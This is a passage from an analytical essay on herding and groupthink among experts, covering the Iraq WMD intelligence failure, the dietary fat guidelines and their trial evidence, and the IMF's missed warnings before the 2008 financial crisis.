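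Allied governments added to the problem by exchanging reports without naming their sources, so one informant's claims could reach an agency by several routes. The commission gave this exchange as one reason why Western services agreed about Iraq, and called it "groupthink" on an international scale. The CIA also received three reports that Iraq had bought uranium from Niger, all from one foreign service. It later concluded that they were based on forged documents, one of which gave the wrong weekday for a meeting on July 7, 2000.

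A standard statistical formula shows how much such agreement is worth. Suppose that n agencies estimate the size of a stockpile and that their errors are typically equally large. Call the average squared error of one estimate σ², and let ρ be the correlation between any two agencies' errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average of all n estimates then has an expected squared error of

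σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

The average of k fully independent estimates would have an expected squared error of σ²/k. Setting the two equal and solving for k gives the effective number of independent opinions:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Ten agencies whose errors correlate at 0.5 provide as much evidence as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. Adding agencies hardly helps, since a hundred would be equivalent to 1.98 and no number could exceed two. If the correlation were only 0.1, ten agencies would be equivalent to 5.3. Curveball's hundred reports depended on his honesty, so they provided little more evidence that the laboratories existed than a single report would have.

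Nobody has measured this correlation for the agencies, so 0.5 is only an illustration. The formula gives the same result whether the agencies copied one another or independently believed the same liar, so it can show that their agreement was weak evidence, but not that herding produced it.

### What the dissenters disputed

Three offices recorded disagreements in the estimate. The State Department's intelligence bureau went furthest. It saw no compelling case that Iraq had "an integrated and comprehensive approach" to getting nuclear weapons, thought the tubes were probably for rockets, and called the reports of uranium from Africa "highly dubious". But it accepted that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to keep or acquire the means to build them.

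The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but still agreed that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme. It relied on other purchases, such as magnets and balancing machines, and on the uranium reports, to which no other agency gave much weight. The CIA and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency would not have reached that conclusion without the tubes. The phrase "most agencies" therefore covered two incompatible arguments. Someone who believed the Energy Department about the tubes and the CIA about everything else would have had no grounds for concluding that Iraq was restarting the programme.

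An Energy Department analyst later told the WMD Commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war and say" that Iraq was not restarting its programme. Supporting a charge of reputational herding requires this kind of admission, and this is the clearest one on record in the Iraq case. The same analyst denied that anyone had put political pressure on the department, directly or indirectly.

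Air Force intelligence disputed only the purpose of Iraq's small drones. Most agencies thought Iraq probably meant to use them to spread germ weapons, and they worried about an attack on the United States because an Iraqi buyer had ordered software that included U.S. maps. The Air Force thought the drones were mainly for reconnaissance, though it conceded that they could carry such weapons. The Survey Group agreed with the Air Force about the drones' purpose, and Iraqi officials told the group that the software had come in a package with the autopilots.

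None of the three recorded a dissent from the judgment that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The dissents were strongest where an agency had its own expertise, as the Energy Department had on centrifuges and the Air Force on aircraft. No agency had a good source on the mobile laboratories to compare with Curveball.

### Groupthink, presumption or pressure

In July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee blamed "group think" for the faulty intelligence on Iraq's weapons. It found that the agencies collectively presumed Iraq had active weapons programmes, so strongly that they did not use their own procedures for challenging assumptions. Kerr (2004), in *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, reports the committee's finding that the main judgments either overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it. Senator Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, told reporters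 that this was also "a global intelligence failure" (PBS, 2004). In Britain, Lord Butler's inquiry reached a similar conclusion, which the security think tank BASIC (2018) emphasises in a paper on the lessons for British policy.

The WMD Commission described the same fault differently. In its account, analysts began with the reasonable hypothesis that Iraq still had banned weapons, since it had used chemical weapons, had obstructed UN inspectors, and before 1991 had hidden a nuclear programme much larger than the agencies suspected. Over time the hypothesis hardened into a presumption, and analysts began to demand proof that Iraq did not have weapons. In twelve years they did not produce one paper on whether Saddam might have destroyed them. Before the war several informants said that Iraq had none, but intelligence officers tended to dismiss such reports as disinformation.

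This explanation depends less on analysts copying one another than the Senate's does. Many analysts could have formed the same presumption from the same history, and all of them remembered having underestimated Iraq before. But the commission also found that analysts inherited assumptions instead of testing them, so someone new to the subject would have learned the conclusion along with the evidence. The national intelligence officer for the region said it would have been very hard to publish the idea that Iraq had disarmed, even as devil's advocacy.

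The commission found no sign that officials had made analysts change a judgment, and every analyst it asked denied that this had happened. The CIA's ombudsman reached the same conclusion after confidential interviews, although he thought the Iraq analysts had been under more pressure to produce work quickly than any others in the agency's history. The analysts' denials are weaker evidence than documents would be, because few professionals would admit to bending their conclusions. People can also adjust to what their superiors want without being told to. Analysts in the CIA's weapons centre told the commission that managers rewarded judgments that fitted the consensus and discouraged those that did not.

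Yet a survey in April 2004 suggests that the centre was not unusual. Of the centre's analysts, 17% said that some managers with strong views made it difficult to publish opposing ones, compared with 23% across the CIA's whole analytical branch. If pressure to conform explains the Iraq error, one would expect it to have been worse in the office responsible, but by this measure it was slightly milder. The survey was taken after the war, though, and the office may have changed its habits by then.

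Some critics still suspect political influence. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argues that the shift from earlier assessments to the October 2002 estimate "suggests, but does not prove" that policymakers' views had begun to sway the agencies. The timing supports this only in part. The agencies began to raise their biological assessment in early 2000, under President Clinton, when Curveball's reports arrived, and raised their nuclear one in 2001, when the tubes were discovered. The chemical assessment changed most in 2002, as war approached. Analysts had new information there too, but they also told the commission that the prospect of war had led them to assume the worst.

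The Senate committee's inquiry was also incomplete, because it put off comparing officials' public statements with the intelligence and the White House refused to let it see the daily briefs. The public version of the estimate, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), was worded more confidently than the secret one. In the secret text the agencies wrote "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes, but the public text began with "Iraq has continued". The commission blamed the difference on a clumsy attempt to reconcile two documents that the agencies had drafted separately.

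In *Why Intelligence Fails*, Robert Jervis (2010), a political scientist who studied the failure for the government, rejects both popular explanations, groupthink and political pressure. He argues that "groupthink" describes small groups, not whole bureaucracies. These bureaucracies were rivals and argued about the tubes for well over a year. Against the political pressure explanation, he points out that the intelligence services of countries that opposed the war also believed Iraq had weapons. American analysts also resisted the Bush administration when it wanted them to find close ties between Saddam and al-Qaeda.

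The agreement of foreign services is good evidence that political pressure did not produce the belief, since the White House had no power over French or Russian analysts. It is much weaker evidence that the belief was well founded. Although Germany opposed the war, Curveball's story came from the German service, so German and American agreement about mobile laboratories did not count as two independent opinions. The al-Qaeda example shows that analysts could resist pressure to accept a claim they doubted. They may have resisted less when officials wanted to hear something the analysts already believed.

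Jervis also objects to the method of most inquiries. Investigators study a failure, find that the analysts shared assumptions and agreed with one another, and conclude that this caused the error. But they seldom look at successes, which may show just as much agreement. Without that comparison, they can't tell whether agreement contributed to the mistake.

In the same estimate, and with the same suspicions of Saddam, the agencies were right that Iraq's missiles broke the UN limit. The WMD Commission suggests that instruments outside Iraq could answer some questions about missiles, while judgments about intentions depended on informants. In this case, the right and wrong answers differed more in the quality of the evidence than in the analysts' state of mind. One success doesn't show much, and the agencies were still wrong about some details of the missiles. For example, they thought Iraq still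 had a few dozen Scuds.

Jervis concludes that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but would not have led them to a fundamentally different view. He argues that at several points their inferences explained the information better than the truth did. He also doubts that a more honest estimate would have prevented the war. Roberts, however, acknowledged that Congress might not have authorised force if it had received correct information, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned*.

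### Who could have known before March 2003

Many of the warning signs were on record before the invasion on 19 March 2003, but few people could see more than one or two of them.

| Date | Sign | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Satellite pictures showed a wall across the route that Curveball said the mobile laboratories used | CIA weapons analysts and two foreign services |
| August 2001 | The Energy Department published the dimensions of Iraq's rocket tubes | Readers of its reports, though apparently not the Army's rocket analysts |
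| April 2002 | A second foreign service said that some of Curveball's behaviour was typical of fabricators | CIA weapons analysts |
| May 2002 | The Defense HUMINT Service warned that the exile group's source was a fabricator | Intelligence agencies and senior policymakers |
| Autumn 2002 | A German representative told a CIA division chief that Curveball might be a fabricator | CIA operations officers and some of their superiors |
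| October 2002 | Three offices recorded dissents, and the agencies admitted how little they knew | Readers of the secret estimate |
| By March 2003 | UN nuclear inspectors concluded that the tubes were for rockets and the Niger documents were forgeries | The public |

The CIA's weapons analysts knew the most about Curveball, and they also explained away the most evidence against him. They suggested that the wall might be a temporary structure built to fool American satellites. At a heated meeting in December 2002, an operations officer argued that nobody had properly checked him and that the agency should not rely on him. A weapons analyst replied that his information was detailed, accurate and corroborated, and she prevailed. The officer's division chief had at first thought the German warning was unimportant because he assumed the agency had other sources on the mobile laboratories.

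None of this reached Powell, who spent days at CIA headquarters trying to remove doubtful claims from his speech. The division chief says he warned both Tenet and Tenet's deputy shortly before Powell spoke, but neither man remembers it.

Outsiders could see more of the dispute over the nuclear judgment than of the problems with the biological one. Newspapers had reported that the agencies disagreed about the tubes, and on 7 March 2003 the head of the UN's nuclear agency told the Security Council that the Niger documents were not authentic. The public had never heard of Curveball. It knew only that UN inspectors, back in Iraq since November, had found no stocks of germ weapons. The CIA attributed such failures to concealment, telling a senior policymaker that years of fruitless searches for the mobile laboratories showed how well Iraq had hidden them. An outsider could therefore have made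 a strong case against the nuclear judgment but had little evidence against the biological one, in which the agencies had declared more confidence.

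## Compare the advice with the trials behind it: dietary fat

Researchers can test dietary advice by experiment, which nobody could do for the claim that Iraq had weapons. In a randomised trial, they assign people at random to a new diet or their usual one, then count the heart attacks and deaths in each group. They had finished several such trials before the US government advised the whole country to eat less fat, so a critic can compare the advice with the results.

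The popular story that experts were wrong about "fat" merges three recommendations. All three appear in *Dietary Goals for the United States* (1977), a report from the Senate Select Committee on Nutrition and Human Needs. The committee, under Senator George McGovern, advised Americans to:

- cut total fat from about 40% of their calories to 30%
- cut saturated fat, which comes mostly from meat and dairy products, from about 16% of calories to 10%
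- cut the cholesterol in their food from about 600 milligrams a day to 300 (an egg has about 250)

The advice rested on two kinds of evidence. Feeding studies had shown that saturated fat raises blood cholesterol, that polyunsaturated fat (plentiful in corn and soybean oil) lowers it, and that cholesterol in food has a smaller effect than saturated fat. Population studies had shown that people with high blood cholesterol had more heart disease. But only trials could show whether a new diet would prevent heart attacks, because it might lower cholesterol too little or do harm in some other way.

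### How the advice became official

The idea's best-known advocate was Ancel Keys, a physiologist at the University of Minnesota. In 1953 he compared six countries and found more heart disease where people ate more fat. Critics objected that he had used only six of the 22 countries for which figures existed. According to Tierney's New York Times column *Diet and Fat* (2007), the American Heart Association judged in 1957 that the evidence "does not stand up to critical examination". By 1961 the association was advising people who had already had a heart attack to eat less saturated fat. Keys and an ally had joined the committee that wrote the advice.

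Keys also led the Seven Countries Study, which followed 12,763 men in Europe, the United States and Japan. *Dietary Saturated Fats and Health*, a critical review, treats this study as the main evidence behind the Heart Association's advice and notes that his team recorded the diets of fewer than 5% of the men. But Keys began collecting the data only in 1958, so he must have had few results by 1961.

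Over the next fifteen years the advice spread from heart patients to everyone. The Senate committee could list a dozen expert panels, from nine countries, that had advised the general public on fat. Its main scientific adviser, the Harvard nutritionist Mark Hegsted, said the question was "not why should we change our diet but why not?"

Many scientists objected. Edward Ahrens, who studied blood fats at Rockefeller University, called the advice "premature, hence unwise". The American Medical Association thought the evidence inconclusive and warned of possible harm. In October 1977 Canada's health department decided that most people did not need to limit cholesterol in food. Three senators on the committee wrote in a foreword to the second edition that scientists disagreed about whether changing one's diet would help.

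The best evidence of a consensus is a survey of more than 200 scientists in 23 countries by Kaare Norum of the University of Oslo. About 92% thought scientists knew enough to recommend a moderate change in diet. Norum also reported that 99.9% saw some connection between diet and heart disease, an odd figure, since a single dissenter among 200 would lower it to 99.5%. Most experts supported the general direction of the advice, but they agreed less on the numbers, and least on cholesterol in food.

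In February 1980 the departments of agriculture and health issued the first *Dietary Guidelines for Americans*, which included advice against eating too much fat. Three months later the Food and Nutrition Board of the National Academy of Sciences published *Toward Healthful Diets*, a 24-page statement. It held that officials should prove a dietary change safe and effective before recommending it to healthy people. Newspapers took this to mean that the public could stop worrying about fat and cholesterol, and critics accused board members of conflicts of interest.

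Congress's audit office, the GAO, later examined the dispute, focusing mainly on cancer. Its *National Academy of Sciences' Reports On Diet And Health* (1984) concludes that the Academy followed its usual procedures, although the Academy would not let the auditors see its files on members' possible biases. The auditors also criticised the board for not fully explaining how it reached its conclusions.

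The official position then hardened. In 1984 a panel at the National Institutes of Health recommended the 30% and 10% limits for everyone over the age of two. In *The Surgeon General's Report on Nutrition and Health* (1988), Surgeon General C. Everett Koop called the science behind the report as a whole "even more impressive than that for tobacco and health in 1964". The report also covered salt, alcohol, fibre and body weight, but its main target was fatty food.

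### The charge of an informational cascade

Tierney opened his column with Koop's sentence. Drawing on *Good Calories, Bad Calories*, by the science journalist Gary Taubes, he argued that Koop had gone wrong "by listening to everyone else". In his account, Keys spoke first and confidently, and the Heart Association followed him. McGovern's staff, who according to Taubes hardly knew that scientists disagreed, followed the association and Hegsted. An agriculture official who admired the Senate report then hired Hegsted to help write the national guidelines. Each endorsement made the next one easier, although nobody had added much evidence.

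Tierney cites the cascade model of Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, which requires that people see one another's verdicts but not the evidence. Many who endorsed the advice were in that position. When McGovern confronted Ahrens with Norum's survey, Ahrens replied that most of the respondents did not work in the field and relied on second-hand knowledge. He said he would hate to see "anything that smacks of a Gallup poll" settle the issue.

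The model fits the specialists less well. Robert Levy, who directed the government's heart institute, knew the trials in detail. He told the Senate committee in February 1977 that none had shown fewer heart attacks or deaths, but he still favoured prevention through diet. He relied on population studies and on experiments in which monkeys' arteries improved when researchers changed their diet. He may have given that evidence too much weight, but he was not copying other people's conclusions.

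Tierney adds that the cascade later became a "reputational" one, in which questioning the advice could damage a career. His example is the attack on the Academy's board in 1980. By then a dozen panels had made their recommendations, so the attack may help explain why the consensus lasted, but not how it formed.

### What the trials had shown by 1980

Four randomised trials in the 1960s tested a changed diet in people who had already had a heart attack. In Oslo, men who replaced saturated with polyunsaturated fat had fewer repeat heart attacks and less chest pain, though not significantly fewer deaths overall. The other three, which tested corn oil, soya-bean oil and a low-fat diet, gave negative or unclear results. Levy's summary was a little too harsh, because he seems to have discounted the Oslo trial.

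The Senate committee gave more space to a study in two Finnish mental hospitals, where coronary disease was less than half as common on the experimental diet (14.4 cases per 1,000 man-years against 33.0). The study was not a randomised trial, because the investigators assigned the diet to a whole hospital at a time. They swapped the hospitals' diets after six years, by which time many of the original patients had been replaced by others.

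In 2015 Zoë Harcombe and colleagues pooled the six randomised trials published before the British guidelines of 1983. As FoodNavigator's *Study claims fat guidelines 'should not have been introduced'* reports, the trials covered 2,467 men. There were 370 deaths in the diet groups and 370 in the comparison groups. Heart disease killed 207 men on the diets and 216 in the comparison groups. If the groups were about the same size, that gives these relative risks, where 1 means no effect:

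| Outcome | Deaths on the diet | Deaths in comparison group | Rough relative risk | Rough margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 370 | 370 | 1.00 | 0.87 to 1.16 |
| Death from heart disease | 207 | 216 | 0.96 | 0.79 to 1.16 |

Harcombe's team concluded that governments should never have introduced the advice. They also noted that no trial had included women or tested the limits governments adopted.

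Several scientists objected that Harcombe's team had considered only randomised trials. Tom Sanders, a nutritionist at King's College London, said their conclusion did not take account of all the evidence available at the time. Richard Mithen of the Institute of Food Research noted that most dietary advice depends on population studies, because trials large enough to detect small effects are very hard to run. The margins of error support this point, since the trials gave no good reason to expect a 20% fall in deaths from heart disease but could not rule one out.

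Two further trials ended in 1973, and the results of both counted against the theory. Keys helped to lead the larger one, the Minnesota Coronary Experiment, which covered more than 9,400 people in mental hospitals and nursing homes, almost four times as many as Harcombe's six trials combined. Half of them ate corn oil in place of saturated fat. *The Lipid–Heart Hypothesis and the Keys Equation Defined the Dietary Guidelines*, a review by critics of the official advice, reports that average blood cholesterol fell by 31 mg per decilitre on corn oil and by 5 on the ordinary hospital diet. It also reports 27.2 heart attacks and sudden deaths per 1,000 person-years on corn oil and 25.7 on the ordinary diet, a difference that could easily be chance.

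Keys's colleague Ivan Frantz published those results only in 1989. Ramsden and colleagues recovered the raw data and reported in *Re-evaluation of the traditional diet-heart hypothesis* (2016) that the people whose cholesterol fell most were the most likely to die. Serious illness also lowers cholesterol, so this does not prove that the diet killed them. But the corn oil lowered cholesterol, as the theory predicted, without producing the expected benefit.

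The second trial, in Sydney, involved 458 men with recent heart trouble. About 18% of the men who switched to safflower oil died (roughly 39), compared with about 12% of those who didn't switch (roughly 28). The investigators published the overall death rates in 1978, but the figures for heart disease weren't published until 2013.

### Which trials the reviewers cited

Most doctors learned about these trials from review articles. Leng (2018), in *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence*, collected 62 reviews from 1969 to 1984 that discussed at least one of the four heart-patient trials. He checked which trials each review cited and sorted the reviews by whether the reviewers thought the trial evidence supported a change of diet.

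| Reviewers' reading of the trials | Reviews | Cited Oslo | Citations of the other three trials | Share of possible citations made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive | 28 | 28 | 9 | 33% |
| Neutral | 17 | 17 | 29 | 68% |
| Unsupportive | 17 | 12 | 26 | 56% |

Of the 28 supportive reviews, 23 cited only the Oslo trial. The sceptics were also selective, but less often. Five of their 17 reviews cited only unfavourable trials. Across all three groups, 27 reviews cited a single trial, and it was always Oslo. No review cited the Sydney trial before 1985, seven years after its death rates were published.

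The figures partly reflect how Leng sorted the reviews, since a reviewer who mentions only a favourable trial is likely to describe the trial evidence as favourable. The reviewers may also have had good reasons for supporting the diet, such as the population studies. But a reader who consulted ten supportive reviews would probably have found the same trial in all of them and never learned of the three others.

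Leng considers several explanations. Reviewers may have copied references from earlier reviews without looking for more, which would be a citation cascade. They may have preferred the Oslo trial because it was the only one of the four with a statistically significant result, but then neutral and sceptical reviewers should have neglected the other trials just as much. Or they may have made up their minds before choosing the evidence. The citation counts cannot show which happened.

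Leng's dates also complicate the story of a hardening consensus. Supportive reviews outnumbered unsupportive ones by 12 to 4 in the first seven years and by 16 to 13 in the next eight, so published opinion on these trials was more evenly split in the years before the 1984 panel than at the start. Leng warns against using his findings in today's argument about fat, since researchers have done much more work since.

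### What later trials showed

The largest test of the total-fat advice was the Women's Health Initiative, an American trial that enrolled tens of thousands of women to see whether a low-fat diet would prevent breast cancer. The women on the diet ate less fat of every kind and replaced it mainly with carbohydrate. Sanders notes in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review study looking at saturated fat intake* that they were no less likely to die of cardiovascular disease.

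The saturated-fat advice has done better in trials. In a 2020 review of 15 trials by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical trials, people who ate less saturated fat had 21% fewer cardiovascular events (heart attacks, strokes and similar outcomes combined), but there was little or no effect on deaths, according to *Saturated fats, dairy foods and cardiovascular health*. Defenders of the advice say the trials were too short to show fewer deaths. Sceptics can reply that doctors use more judgment in diagnosing some of the combined events than in recording a death.

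*Effect of Interventions Aimed at Reducing or Modifying Saturated Fat Intake* (Steen, Klatt and colleagues, 2025) pooled 17 trials with 66,337 participants. With less saturated fat, the relative risk was 0.96 for death from any cause, 0.93 for cardiovascular death and 0.86 for non-fatal heart attack, but the margin of error for each included 1, which means no effect. The clearest result was for people who replaced saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat, whose relative risk of a non-fatal heart attack was 0.75, with a margin of error from 0.58 to 0.99.

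Steen and colleagues concluded that people at high risk may benefit substantially, while people at low risk get little or no benefit over five years. The difference comes largely from the starting risk. If the figure of 0.75 is right for everyone, the change prevents 25 heart attacks in a group of 1,000 people who would otherwise have 100 within five years, and five in a group that would have 20. The reviewers had decided that a benefit mattered only if it spared at least ten people in 1,000 a non-fatal event, so the benefit to the second group is too small. A health minister might still care about it, because it would mean 5,000 fewer heart attacks in a population of a million.

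In other criticism of the review, Nita Forouhi, a Cambridge epidemiologist, told the Science Media Centre that five years may be too short to see a benefit in healthy people. She also objected that by far the largest trial in the pool, the Women's Health Initiative, was not designed to test saturated fat. Sanders added that most of the other trials date from the 1960s and 1970s, when people ate much more saturated fat than they do now.

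The US guidelines of January 2026 kept the limit of 10% of calories from saturated fat, although members of the administration had said they would drop it. But the new food pyramid prominently features steak, butter and whole milk. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Dietary Guidelines for Americans 2025-2030* calculates that the limit is about 22 grams on a diet of 2,000 calories a day. Three servings of full-fat dairy supply 17 grams, and adding a tablespoon of butter takes the total over the limit. Stanford Medicine's *What the 2025–2030 Dietary Guidelines Get Right* also criticizes the conflict between the limit and the pyramid.

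| Advice in 1977 | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Total fat at 30% of calories | Failed as a way to prevent heart disease. Nutritionists now stress the type of fat |
| Saturated fat at 10% of calories | Survived, with moderate support for people at high risk and weak support for others |
| Cholesterol in food at 300 mg a day | US guidelines dropped the number in 2015 |

The part of the advice that has held up best is close to what the American Heart Association told heart patients in 1961. Experts went wrong mostly by extending that advice to healthy people and to every kind of fat, and by claiming too much certainty.

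### Industry money and the case for early advice

Some critics blame sugar industry money rather than herding. The industry paid for a 1967 review in which Hegsted and two Harvard colleagues played down sugar's part in heart disease, and they did not disclose the payment. But in 1977 Hegsted publicly recommended less sugar as well as less fat, and the Senate committee proposed cutting refined sugar by about 45%.

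Meat and egg producers pushed in the other direction. They obtained extra hearings on the *Dietary Goals*, and the second edition no longer told people to eat less meat. Opponents of the Academy's board pointed to members' work for the food industry, and some reviewers behind the 2026 guidelines had ties to beef and dairy companies. Industry money was on both sides, so it is a poor explanation for why most experts took the same side.

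A better defence of the experts is that governments often have to give advice before the evidence is complete. At a hearing in July 1977 Robert Olson of St. Louis University pleaded for more research first. McGovern replied that senators "don't have the luxury" of waiting for every last shred of evidence, as footage from Retro Report shows. A simple rule captures the argument. Let p be the probability that a diet works, B the benefit if it does, and C the cost of changing diets whether it works or not. The advice is worth giving if

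p × B > C

If C is close to zero, even a small p is enough to justify the advice. Hegsted could identify no risk in eating less fat, so the conclusion followed easily for him.

The weak point is C. People who eat less fat usually eat more of something else, and few had studied what that would be. *The Origins of the Obesity Epidemic in the USA* reports that fat fell from 36.7% to 32.3% of American men's calories between the late 1970s and 2000. But people also ate more in total, so the amount of fat they ate seems to have risen slightly. *Alternative Dietary Patterns for Americans* blames the guidelines for the rise in obesity and diabetes, and reports that in 2000 the government's advisory committee worried that low-fat advice might lead people to eat too much carbohydrate. The timing fits, but much else about American life changed in those years, so it does not prove that the guidelines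 were the cause.

The rule can justify giving advice on weak evidence, but not describing that evidence as strong. In 1977, Levy supported prevention while calling the benefit of lowering cholesterol "unproven". But the 1984 panel, as quoted by Tierney, said there was "no doubt" that low-fat diets would protect Americans against heart disease.

### Warning signs on record by 1980

The clearest sign of herding was the small number of independent sources. Twelve panels had made recommendations, but they had the same few trials and population studies to draw on. Keys had helped write the Heart Association's advice, led the Seven Countries Study and helped run the Minnesota experiment. Ahrens had complained of the same problem in Norum's survey.

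The panels also shared an assumption that any diet that lowered blood cholesterol would prevent heart disease in proportion, and a critic could see in 1977 that trials had not confirmed this. Supporters explained each disappointing trial by saying that it was too small or had started too late in the patients' lives. Some of these explanations were reasonable, since the trials really were small. By 1973 the Minnesota experiment had overcome the problem of size, but almost nobody knew its result, so a critic in 1980 could not have noticed its omission. However, anyone with a medical library could have compared the reviews with the trials and seen that the three unfavourable trials in heart patients had been neglected.

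The evidence that dissenters were punished and advocates rewarded was weaker. The Senate committee printed 869 pages of comments, many of them hostile, and the main attack on dissenters came only after the Academy's board spoke out in May 1980. Hegsted, an advocate, received a government post, but one appointment does not show that a whole profession was chasing rewards.

The evidence supports a charge of herding against the reviewers, doctors and officials who passed on a verdict without checking the trials. The charge is much weaker against specialists such as Levy, who knew the results and judged them differently from Ahrens. In 1980, a careful reader of the trials could have defended advising a male heart attack survivor to replace butter with vegetable oil, but would have had much less reason to advise a healthy woman to cut back on all kinds of fat, since none of the trials that Harcombe's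 team later pooled had included women.

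## Examine incentives, shared models and the spread of forecasts: macroeconomics before 2008

Many doctors who endorsed the advice on dietary fat had never read the trials. The economists who failed to see the 2008 financial crisis coming have less of an excuse, because their own reports mention several of the main dangers. They discounted this evidence, and a critic has to work out why. They may have feared for their careers, relied on the same faulty models or followed one another.

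The crisis began with American house prices, which peaked in 2006. Banks had been bundling mortgages into bonds and selling them to investors, a practice called securitisation. When prices fell and borrowers defaulted, nobody knew which institutions would bear the losses, so banks became afraid to lend to one another. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, and the world entered its worst financial crisis since the 1930s.

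### What economists had agreed on

Critics most often quote Robert Lucas, a Nobel laureate at the University of Chicago. In *Macroeconomic Priorities*, a 2003 lecture to the American Economic Association, he declared that the "central problem of depression prevention has been solved, for all practical purposes". When *Time* asked whether he had changed his mind, he suggested waiting until "the recession/depression actually arrives". But Lucas was only one economist, and his 2003 claim is harder to refute than it looks. American unemployment reached 10% in 2009, compared with about 25% in 1933, so a defender could say that governments did know how to stop a slump from becoming a depression.

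Economists agreed more widely about the "Great Moderation", the calmer growth and inflation in rich countries since the mid-1980s. In a 2004 speech, Ben Bernanke, later head of the US Federal Reserve, considered three explanations: better monetary policy, changes in the structure of the economy, and luck. He gave much of the credit to policy. The calm was real, but many economists also took it as a sign that the financial system had become safer.

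The belief that large banks were sound has the best claim to be a consensus, because officials put it in writing. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) monitors its members' economies and is supposed to warn them of danger. In April 2006 it noted that risky types of mortgage were spreading in the United States, but it expected a weaker housing market to do little harm to the financial system because few borrowers had defaulted in the past and securitisation had spread the risk among many investors. *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), an inquiry by the Fund's Independent Evaluation Office, shows that American, British and other rich-country authorities shared this confidence. Officials told the investigators that most observers, themselves included, had taken too much comfort from the long period of calm.

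### What the standard models left out

Central banks and the IMF relied heavily on dynamic stochastic general equilibrium models. These describe an economy of households and firms that plan ahead, a central bank that sets interest rates, and random shocks such as a jump in the oil price. In the usual version, savings reach borrowers without passing through banks, borrowers always repay, and the economy gradually returns to normal after each shock. Economists could use such a model to estimate how much less people would spend if they became poorer, but it had no banks that could fail, so it could not show losses spreading from one lender to the next.

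IMF economists analysed Britain in the same way. They worried that house prices might fall, but they studied the effect on consumer spending and not on banks.

Economists had a good reason for choosing these models. Lucas had pointed out in the 1970s that older models projected past behaviour into the future, although people act differently when policy changes. The new models avoided that mistake. According to *Modern Macroeconomics in Practice*, written before the crisis, macroeconomists had come to take policy analysis seriously only if it used models built to meet Lucas's objection. An economist who was worried about banks but had no such model would presumably have struggled to be heard.

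Some economists had modelled part of the danger. In the 1990s Bernanke himself helped develop a theory in which falling asset prices make borrowing harder and so deepen a slump, but most commonly used models left out this effect. Olivier Blanchard, who became the IMF's chief economist in 2008, admitted in 2009 that he had until recently thought financial intermediation (the work of banks and other lenders) "an issue of relatively little importance for economic fluctuations".

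### What the IMF's investigators found

The investigators read internal and published documents, mainly from 2004 to 2007, and interviewed staff, board members and officials from member countries. They asked whether the IMF had noticed the growing weaknesses and told its members about them, but did not expect it to have predicted the date or size of the crisis. They openly used hindsight. They also discarded unusual testimony unless they found other support for it, a reasonable precaution that may make opinion inside the IMF look more uniform than it was.

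In 2001 the IMF started the Vulnerability Exercise, a regular check for countries at risk of a crisis. Using data from September 2007, the staff rated every emerging economy that later needed an IMF programme as having medium or high vulnerability. But the exercise left out rich countries. Some senior staff and board members had proposed including them in 2003–04. Why this didn't happen is unclear, though some senior staff said it would have been uncomfortable to tell the governments concerned. In 2009 the staff applied a new version for rich countries to data from 2006, and the United States, Britain and Iceland came out as high risk. Because the staff designed this version after the crisis, the result shows only that useful data existed in 2006. Whether anyone would have known how to read them then remains uncertain.

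The most embarrassing case is Iceland, whose banks grew from about the size of its annual economic output in 2003 to almost ten times that size. In a 2007 report, IMF staff called the country's medium-term prospects "enviable" and thought its banks could withstand large shocks. A member of the IMF's board objected that Iceland was behaving like a hedge fund, borrowing abroad to buy foreign assets. The IMF then left Iceland without a mission chief, the official who leads its work on a country, for about six months. In August 2008, weeks before Iceland's banks collapsed, the IMF issued a fairly reassuring report on the financial system and a much more alarming one on the economy as a whole.

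The IMF was just as confident about the United States. Its staff wrote in 2007 that the main commercial and investment banks were "in a sound financial position". They first analysed subprime mortgages (loans to people with poor credit) that July, more than six months after the trouble had begun. The American government had refused repeated requests for a full IMF assessment of its financial system. Biagio Bossone, who contributed to the inquiry, argued in a VoxEU column that the refusal "reveals who was running the show". An assessment might not have helped much, since Britain allowed one in 2006 and the IMF concluded that the British banking system was among the strongest in the rich world.

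The inquiry also provides the best evidence about career incentives. Several senior staff members told investigators that expressing strong contrary views could "ruin one's career". Others said that views tended to "gravitate toward the middle", and that nobody was penalized for a conventional assessment that proved wrong. One said of the largest member countries that "you're owned by these governments". These are the conditions for reputational herding. However, they all said this after the crisis, when fear was a more flattering explanation than poor judgment.

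The IMF's treatment of different countries is better evidence because it was recorded at the time. The same unit covered Ireland and Britain, which had similar weaknesses. It warned Ireland that an overheated property market endangered the banks but did not raise the same concern with Britain. IMF staff also worried about how much Switzerland's two largest banks had borrowed. If economists' models had been the only problem, IMF staff should have missed the danger in small countries as well.

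Either fear of powerful governments or respect for their expertise could explain the difference. American and British officials had large teams of economists and confidential data on individual banks, so an IMF economist might sincerely have assumed that they knew better. The investigators called this "intellectual capture". They found that the American authorities had not openly pressed the IMF to change its message, although some other large rich countries had pressed it to soften criticism.

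### Groupthink or an honest misjudgment

The investigators' main finding was "a high degree of groupthink". They meant that the IMF's economists, a cohesive group with similar training, worked within one set of ideas and did not question it. Janis's definition of groupthink required many more symptoms.

IMF staff replied that the word was "as much a description as an explanation". They said they had considered contrary opinions but had weighed them wrongly against the much larger body of evidence behind the mainstream view. They pointed out that most financial experts, from many countries and backgrounds, had also missed the crisis. They added that the people the investigators praised for foreseeing it were hardly diverse themselves. These were macroeconomists with doctorates from American and British universities, and their similar training had not prevented them from seeing the danger.

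This is a good objection to blaming the IMF's own culture for everything, just as the mistakes of foreign spies count against a purely American explanation of the Iraq failure. But it does not show that the experts who agreed had reached their views independently. The IMF largely relied on what the American, British and euro-area authorities told it about finance, so when it declared their banks sound, it was mostly repeating the authorities' opinion.

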